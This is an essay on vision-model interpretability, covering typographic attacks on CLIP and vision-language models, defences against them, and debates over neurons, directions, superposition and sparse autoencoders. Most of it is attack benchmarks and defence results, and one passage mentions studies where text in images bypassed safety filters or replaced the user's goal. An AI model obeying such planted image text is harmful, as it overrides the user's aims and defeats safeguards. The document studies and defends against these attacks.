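According to slides on their work, Goh and colleagues showed CLIP pictures of colour words written in coloured ink and had it choose a colour to complete the caption "my favorite word, written in the color _____". CLIP's error rate was very high when the word and the ink disagreed. Multimodal Neurons notes that CLIP can't take longer over a harder picture, as a person can, so the difficulty shows up only as errors.

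The comparison with the Stroop test is suggestive but loose. A person taking the test understands the instruction and usually gives the right answer after a delay. CLIP has only the caption to indicate that the ink matters, and the word "green" in a caption matches the written word just as "red" matches the ink. The experiment shows that writing outweighs colour in CLIP's score, but not that the same mechanism is at work in people.

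The apple example has a similar problem. The best description of the picture would be "an apple with a note that reads iPod", but a classifier with a fixed list of classes has to choose between "apple" and "iPod". Some of the attack's success may therefore come from this forced choice rather than from what CLIP represents.

### Pulling the word and the object apart

Materzyńska and colleagues examined how closely CLIP ties writing to meaning. They first used only CLIP's image encoder to match photographs to pictures of written class names, for instance a photograph of a playground to the word "playground" on a white background. It chose the right word for 15.6% of photographs of places and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs. Both figures are far above chance, which is below 0.3%, but far below the 37% and 57% that CLIP reached with its image and text encoders together.

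They then made pictures of random strings of letters and had CLIP find the matching string among 20,000 candidates. It succeeded for 62% of these strings, compared with 76% for real words. So CLIP can match spelling even when there is no object for a multimodal neuron to detect, and a typographic attack on a zero-shot classifier could work through spelling alone.

Finally they looked for a part of CLIP's output that holds the visual content without the writing. CLIP's image and text vectors have 512 entries. The researchers trained a matrix W that reduces both to 256 entries, and compared the shorter vectors instead:

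$$\text{score} = \cos(W x_{\text{img}},\; W x_{\text{text}})$$

Training moved the vector for a photograph with a word written on it towards the vector for the same photograph without the word, and away from the vector for the word. A penalty proportional to ‖I − WWᵀ‖ kept the rows of W perpendicular to one another and of length 1, so that W could discard some directions but not stretch the rest. Without the penalty, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell to 13%.

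The test used 180 photographs of 20 objects with 8 different misleading labels. CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of them without the projection and 77.2% with it. But the projection lowered accuracy on ImageNet photographs without added text from 56.7% to 50.4%. With a synthetic word added to each photograph, it raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 40.6%. The paper's claim to separate the two abilities cleanly seems too strong given these results.

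Even this partial success bears on the neuron-level explanation. If CLIP's final vector were the same for an object and its written name, no projection could separate them. Single neurons may respond to both, but the vector as a whole retains much of the difference, which the usual way of scoring an image doesn't use.

### Sticky notes in 1,162 photographs

The 180 photographs cover few objects and words. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues built a larger set in *SCAM* (2026), which first appeared in 2025. Nine people photographed 660 kinds of object, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". Each photograph has two more versions, one with the writing covered in the colour of the note and one with the word added back digitally. Comparing the versions isolates the effect of the writing, since the rest of the scene stays the same.

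CLIP-like models had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Across 99 such models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The accuracy of OpenAI's original ResNet-50 version of CLIP fell from 97.8% to 36.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It chose the written word in almost two out of three photographs. Digital text lowered accuracy more than handwriting did, by 36 points on average.

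Model size made no noticeable difference, but training data did. ViT-B-16 models scored between 68% and 92% on the attacked photographs, depending on their training dataset. One of the lower scores, 71%, came from a model trained on a dataset whose makers had used an OpenAI CLIP model to keep only the images and captions it rated as a good match. Westerhoff and colleagues think that the filter passed on the weakness, which is plausible because a filter that recognises text in images will favour pictures that contain the words of their captions.

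They also tested models that combine an image network with a language model and answer questions in words:

| Model | Without the word | With the word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 13 billion weights | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion weights | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models use the same CLIP image network, which scored 33.9% on its own. Most of the errors disappear when it is paired with a larger language model, so the image network's activations must still contain enough information to identify the object. The comparison isn't exact, because LLaVA receives a separate vector for each image patch, while CLIP's own score uses a single vector for the whole image. The result still agrees with the projection experiment.

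The image network accounts for only part of the weakness, though. When Westerhoff and colleagues replaced it with one that had resisted the attacks better, and kept the language model and training the same, robustness did not clearly improve and overall performance fell. The newest model in the table dates from May 2025, so these results don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

For models that follow instructions, misidentifying an object may be the lesser problem. *Dyslexify* (2025) cites studies in which text inside an image bypassed a model's safety filters or replaced the user's goal with another. The model may have read the text correctly and followed it, in which case better object recognition wouldn't help.

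### Suppressing the ability to read

Later defences act on the parts of the network that process writing. Most target vision transformers, in which an extra vector, the *class token*, collects the information used to compute the final score. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) summarizes research finding that, in models of various sizes, certain attention heads in the later layers carry information about written words from the image patches to the class token. *Dyslexify* suppresses the responsible components while the model runs, without retraining it or computing gradients.

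*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) instead suppresses learned directions that encode writing. It finds these by comparing photographs with copies to which a program has added a word, and also suppresses others that point nearly the same way. The study compares this method with that of *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), which puts a learned token in front of each class name and leaves the image network unchanged. RTA-100, PAINT and the 180 photographs all show real objects with misleading text.

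| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | The 180 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Learned directions | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The defences produce large gains only on the set with the least variety of objects and words. On the other two sets, at least a quarter of the answers are still wrong with every defence.

Writing in an image can also help CLIP classify it. In *Pixels still beat text*, a replication on small photographs in ten classes, CLIP was right 87.4% of the time without labels and 100% when a handwritten sticker gave the correct class. A defence that removes the effect of false labels is likely to remove much of this benefit.

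Researchers in 2026 still treat the problem as unsolved. *Not What You Asked For* tests printed stickers against a household robot, which could pick up the wrong object if it misreads a label. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026) isolates the transformer components that mainly encode words and intervenes on them without training. Applying the method to the image networks of several recent vision-language models substantially improved their answers to questions about images with misleading text. Those models were therefore still vulnerable to the attack five years after the Distill essay described it.

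## Neurons or directions

Channel 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cats, foxes and cars, led Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert to doubt in 2017 that single neurons are the right units to study. *Zoom In* later rejected the explanation that the channel simply detects pairs of round, shiny things, such as cats' eyes and headlights, because its optimized images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. Goh and colleagues likewise concluded that the channel detects a cat or a car, since a detector of shiny pairs would not need a complete cat's head, whiskers included, in one image and the chrome and corners of a car in another.

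Researchers had seen such mixtures before. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* shows a hidden unit in another classifier whose visualization merges a yellow dog with a bathtub, and reports that optimization often produces the same hybrid regardless of the starting image.

If single channels respond to more than one subject, other directions might separate the subjects better. But a layer with 512 channels has infinitely many of these directions, so researchers need a way to choose which to study.

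### Channels against random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether individual units are more meaningful than random directions in activation space. From images the network had not trained on, they picked those with the highest activation for one unit, then did the same for random directions. On handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction shared a stroke or a loop, just as those for a unit did. On photographs, the top images for units and for random directions also looked equally coherent. The researchers concluded that the activation space as a whole, rather than the individual units, holds the meaning.

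They judged this by eye from a few rows of images, and that test is easy to pass. If a layer gives similar images similar activation vectors, the images farthest along almost any direction will resemble one another.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set a stricter test. They collected photographs in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of about 1,200 concepts, such as "dog", "wheel" or "striped". For each channel they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the labelled regions:

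$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in either region}}$$

If a channel marks 1,000 pixels, people labelled 3,000 as "dog", and 400 pixels are in both regions, the score is 400 / 3,600, or 0.11. A channel counted as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it with an overlap of about 8%, but Bau and his co-authors report that other thresholds did not change the ranking of networks.

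They then applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older network that they had trained on photographs of places. Each new channel was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations produced smaller drops. The rotated layer still contains exactly the same information, because the next layer could undo the rotation. A network can therefore be equally accurate with far fewer interpretable units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop for a second network too.

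*Feature Visualization* describes its authors' experience as consistent with both findings, since random directions often looked interpretable to them, but less often than channels. The two findings are compatible because images can share a vague similarity, which is enough to pass the 2013 test, without matching anything that people have labelled.

A likely reason for the channels' advantage is that the cut-off at zero acts on each channel separately. Two features with separate channels get separate thresholds, so weak evidence for one can't cancel evidence for the other. Training therefore somewhat favors lining features up with channels. But Bau's experiment only shows that channels are better than random directions, and a carefully chosen set of directions might be better still.

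### What the essays chose

The essays tried several answers:

| Essay | Unit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | Single channels | Some respond to unrelated things |
| *Building Blocks* | Channels, and groups found by matrix factorization | The groups fit only one photograph |
| *Activation Atlas* | Averages of activation vectors from many photographs | An average can merge separate features, such as sand and water |
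| *Zoom In* | Directions in principle, mostly single channels in practice | Polysemantic neurons |
| *Multimodal Neurons* | Single channels of CLIP | Polysemantic neurons |

*Building Blocks* had suggested replacing mixed neurons with other directions, and pointed to early work on directions that keep their meaning across photographs. The circuits articles nevertheless went back to channels, probably for a practical reason. The weight between two channels is a number that anyone can look up in the trained network. The glossary of *Zoom In* also defines the weight between two directions u and v:

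$$w_{uv} = u \, W \, v^T$$

W is the table of weights between the two layers. With 512 channels in each layer, this sum has 262,144 terms. A computer can add them quickly, so a circuit could be made of directions. But the group lacked a list of directions worth connecting, whereas the network comes with a list of channels.

Goh and his co-authors made the same choice for CLIP. They had the impression that its individual neurons are more interpretable than random directions, similar to the impression reported in the 2017 essay.

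### A car among the dogs

*Zoom In* shows where a polysemantic neuron can come from. One channel in mixed4c detects cars by combining earlier detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights favour windows at the top of the patch it covers and wheels at the bottom.

The car channel feeds a number of channels in the next layer that seem mainly to do other things, in particular to detect dogs. That layer has no car channel of its own. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition*, meaning that the network stores a feature across several neurons that also serve other features.

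The network mixes cars with dogs after it has already separated them, since mixed4c has a fairly pure car channel. The mixture therefore doesn't simply reflect a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues suggest that mixing them saves neurons for more important tasks and does no harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

An invented example with two neurons and three features shows how this could work. A beagle activates only the first neuron, a poodle only the second, and a car activates both. The next layer recovers the features with three simple sums, each cut off at zero:

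| At one position | n₁ | n₂ | Beagle: n₁ − n₂ | Poodle: n₂ − n₁ | Car: n₁ + n₂ − 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Car | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Beagle and poodle | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present. When the two dogs appear at the same position, the next layer wrongly detects a car instead of either dog. Storing three features in two neurons therefore works well only if the features are *sparse*, meaning that few of them occur at once.

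A layer with n neurons has only n directions that are all perpendicular, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in a layer with 512 channels typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so measuring activation along one picks up very little of the other.

The example also shows a weakness in treating features as directions. A beagle that activates the first neuron at 9 instead of 6 still lies in the same direction, but the car sum is now 3. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) raises this as a general problem. In a purely linear network, doubling one layer's activations would double everything after it. With cut-offs, doubling them can switch later neurons on or off, so a direction may have one effect when weak and another when strong. The cut-offs also suppress the interference in the table,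 so a network can't have this kind of superposition without the problem.

The car example is good evidence that a network can mix features it has already separated. It is weaker evidence that saving neurons explains the mixing, because *Zoom In* doesn't show that a later layer recovers the car from the dog channels. One could test this by adding the car's activation pattern to the activations for a photograph without a car and checking whether the scores for car classes rise.

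A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, as the title of an Alignment Forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, suggests. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores "dog" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons, and a rotation separates the features completely. Bau's rotated layer may be full of such neurons. If a layer has more features than neurons, no rotation can give each feature its own neuron. The difference matters in practice because a rotation would be much easier to find than an unknown number of overlapping directions.

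### Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip

Goh and colleagues found that the subjects sharing a polysemantic neuron in CLIP often have a superficial link, whereas the cats and cars that share a neuron in InceptionV1 seem unrelated. One CLIP neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another responds to actors and velociraptors, and another to Christmas and "ass".

*Multimodal Neurons* calls a neuron *conjoined* when it responds to two different subjects that overlap in one facet. Philadelphia and the Philippines have different buildings, food and flags, but their written names begin with the same letters. One neuron responds to this shared spelling and also to the other facets of both places.

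Goh and colleagues offer several explanations for the overlap. It might be left over from early in training, when CLIP could not yet tell the words apart. CLIP might still confuse them in some cases, for example when the letters are very large. Or it may be more efficient to put subjects in the same neuron if they already have something in common. Only the last explanation is a version of superposition, and it changes the original account, in which the car and the dogs could share neurons because they rarely appear together. Conjoined subjects would share a neuron partly because they look alike in writing.

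The links may also be coincidences, as the essay acknowledges. Every subject has many facets, so people can often find something in common between any two. To check this, researchers could pair subjects from different neurons at random and have people who don't know which pairs are real look for links. If they found links almost as often in the random pairs as in the real ones, conjoined neurons would need no special explanation.

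### How much does a selective neuron matter?

All of this assumes that a neuron with a clear meaning is important to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by switching units off. They first measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

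Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for "beagle" and 2 for everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to beagles scores 1.

They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network became. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing a highly selective channel did no more harm than removing an unselective one.

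Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the same photographs. The five that did best on new images relied less on individual units than the five that did worst, losing less accuracy when units were removed. *Batch normalization*, a common training step that rescales activations, also made networks less reliant on single units, and it made their channels less selective for particular classes. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, a year before batch normalization appeared. This might partly explain why its channels seem unusually meaningful, though being selective for a class is not the same as having a clear meaning.

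Switching off a unit in a trained network can't show whether selectivity helps during training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added a term to the training objective that raises or lowers class selectivity. Lowering it increased the accuracy of a ResNet18 by more than 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A smaller network, trained on photographs in ten classes, lost no accuracy when they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when they cut it nearly to zero. Raising selectivity significantly lowered accuracy in every model and dataset they tried. They advise caution about treating the properties of single units as representative of how a network works.

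These careful experiments count against the idea that a good network needs a beagle neuron. They are less relevant to the Distill essays because they measure selectivity for *classes*. Curves appear in photographs of nearly every class, so a perfect curve detector would score close to 0. The index would therefore rank curve detectors, the best-studied family of neurons in InceptionV1, among the least selective. Morcos and colleagues state that they did not examine selectivity for features.

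Total accuracy is also a coarse measure of what one channel does. A unit may matter a lot for a few classes and hardly at all for the rest, and other units may make up for its absence, as Gandelsman and colleagues found in CLIP. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), which builds on Network Dissection, looks at single classes instead. It reports, from observing and manipulating individual units, that a scene classifier breaks the recognition of each scene down into visual concepts that matter for that scene.

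The sceptics' results fit quite well with the view that features are directions. If training against selectivity hardly hurts accuracy, the layer must still contain the information about classes, presumably spread over combinations of channels. Studying neurons one by one could miss most of that information.

### Looking for directions with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder supplies what the circuits group lacked in 2020, a list of directions that applies to every photograph. It approximates each activation vector x as a sum:

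$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each d_i is a learned direction, f_i(x) is how strongly it is present, and b is a constant. The program usually learns several times more directions than there are channels. Training penalizes the error of the approximation and, to keep the sum short, the total of the strengths f_i(x). A setting λ fixes the weight of the second penalty.

The example with the beagle, the poodle and the car shows why this can undo superposition. A car gives the activations (4, 4). The autoencoder could describe them as 4 of the beagle direction, (1, 0), plus 4 of the poodle direction, (0, 1), for a total strength of 8. If it also learns the direction (0.71, 0.71), it needs only that one, with a strength of about 5.7. The penalty is therefore lower when the car has its own direction, even though there are only two neurons.

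To look for InceptionV1's missing curve detectors, Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the network's first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b. She trained them on 5 billion activation vectors, with two to eight times as many directions as channels. She sampled positions with large activations more often, because most positions show background and produce small activations.

Besides the missing curve detectors, she found directions that split up confusing channels. Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorize channel 44 of conv2d1, which the autoencoder breaks down into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and striped patterns. Channel 376 of mixed3b detects boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, and appears to split into a general boundary detector and one for fur at the same angle.

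The most instructive case is channel 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves at two very different angles. Ideally, the autoencoder would split it into two curve detectors. It produced those two, but also a third direction that still responds to both curves. Gorton suspected a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ increased, the double-curve direction became weaker and the two single-curve directions became stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends on a value the researcher chooses. Gorton knew what the features should look like because the circuits group had spent months on curves, but nobody has that knowledge for later layers.

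Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples without a systematic comparison. She doesn't repeat Bau's test with learned directions in place of random ones, so the paper doesn't show how often learned directions are clearer than channels. She interprets the directions mainly from optimized images and dataset examples. She samples the dataset examples from ten levels of activation, which is consistent with the 2017 essay's advice and the later experiments with people. She also found that Lucent's PyTorch version of InceptionV1 had a slight change in one layer that significantly altered the network's behaviour. Studies that used the uncorrected version may not describe exactly the same network as the Distill essays.

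To save computation, she first trained on a single branch, meaning one of a block's parallel window sizes, in each of the last two layers, wrongly expecting each feature to stay within one branch. When she trained on all of mixed3b, no feature lay entirely within the 5 by 5 branch. The most concentrated had about 80% of their positive weights there, and many of these were curve detectors. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* also reports examples of superposition across layers. If a feature can extend over several layers, an autoencoder trained on one layer will show only part of it, and so will a circuit diagram that treats each layer separately.

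For CLIP, the evidence for learned directions comes partly from scores such as the one in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, on which larger autoencoders do better. Some of that gain may be almost automatic, because with more directions, each can respond to fewer images, and a smaller set of images is usually more uniform. A direction that responds only to golden retrievers on grass would score very well, but few people would call it a basic unit of vision.

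The experiments on typographic attacks are better evidence, because suppressing directions that encode writing changed CLIP's answers. But Defense-Prefix helped about as much without identifying any directions, so the experiments don't show that learned directions are the best units.

A direction that the network uses can also have more than one meaning. Many of the directions that Gandelsman and colleagues used to describe the effects of CLIP's neurons combine unrelated things, such as ships and cars.
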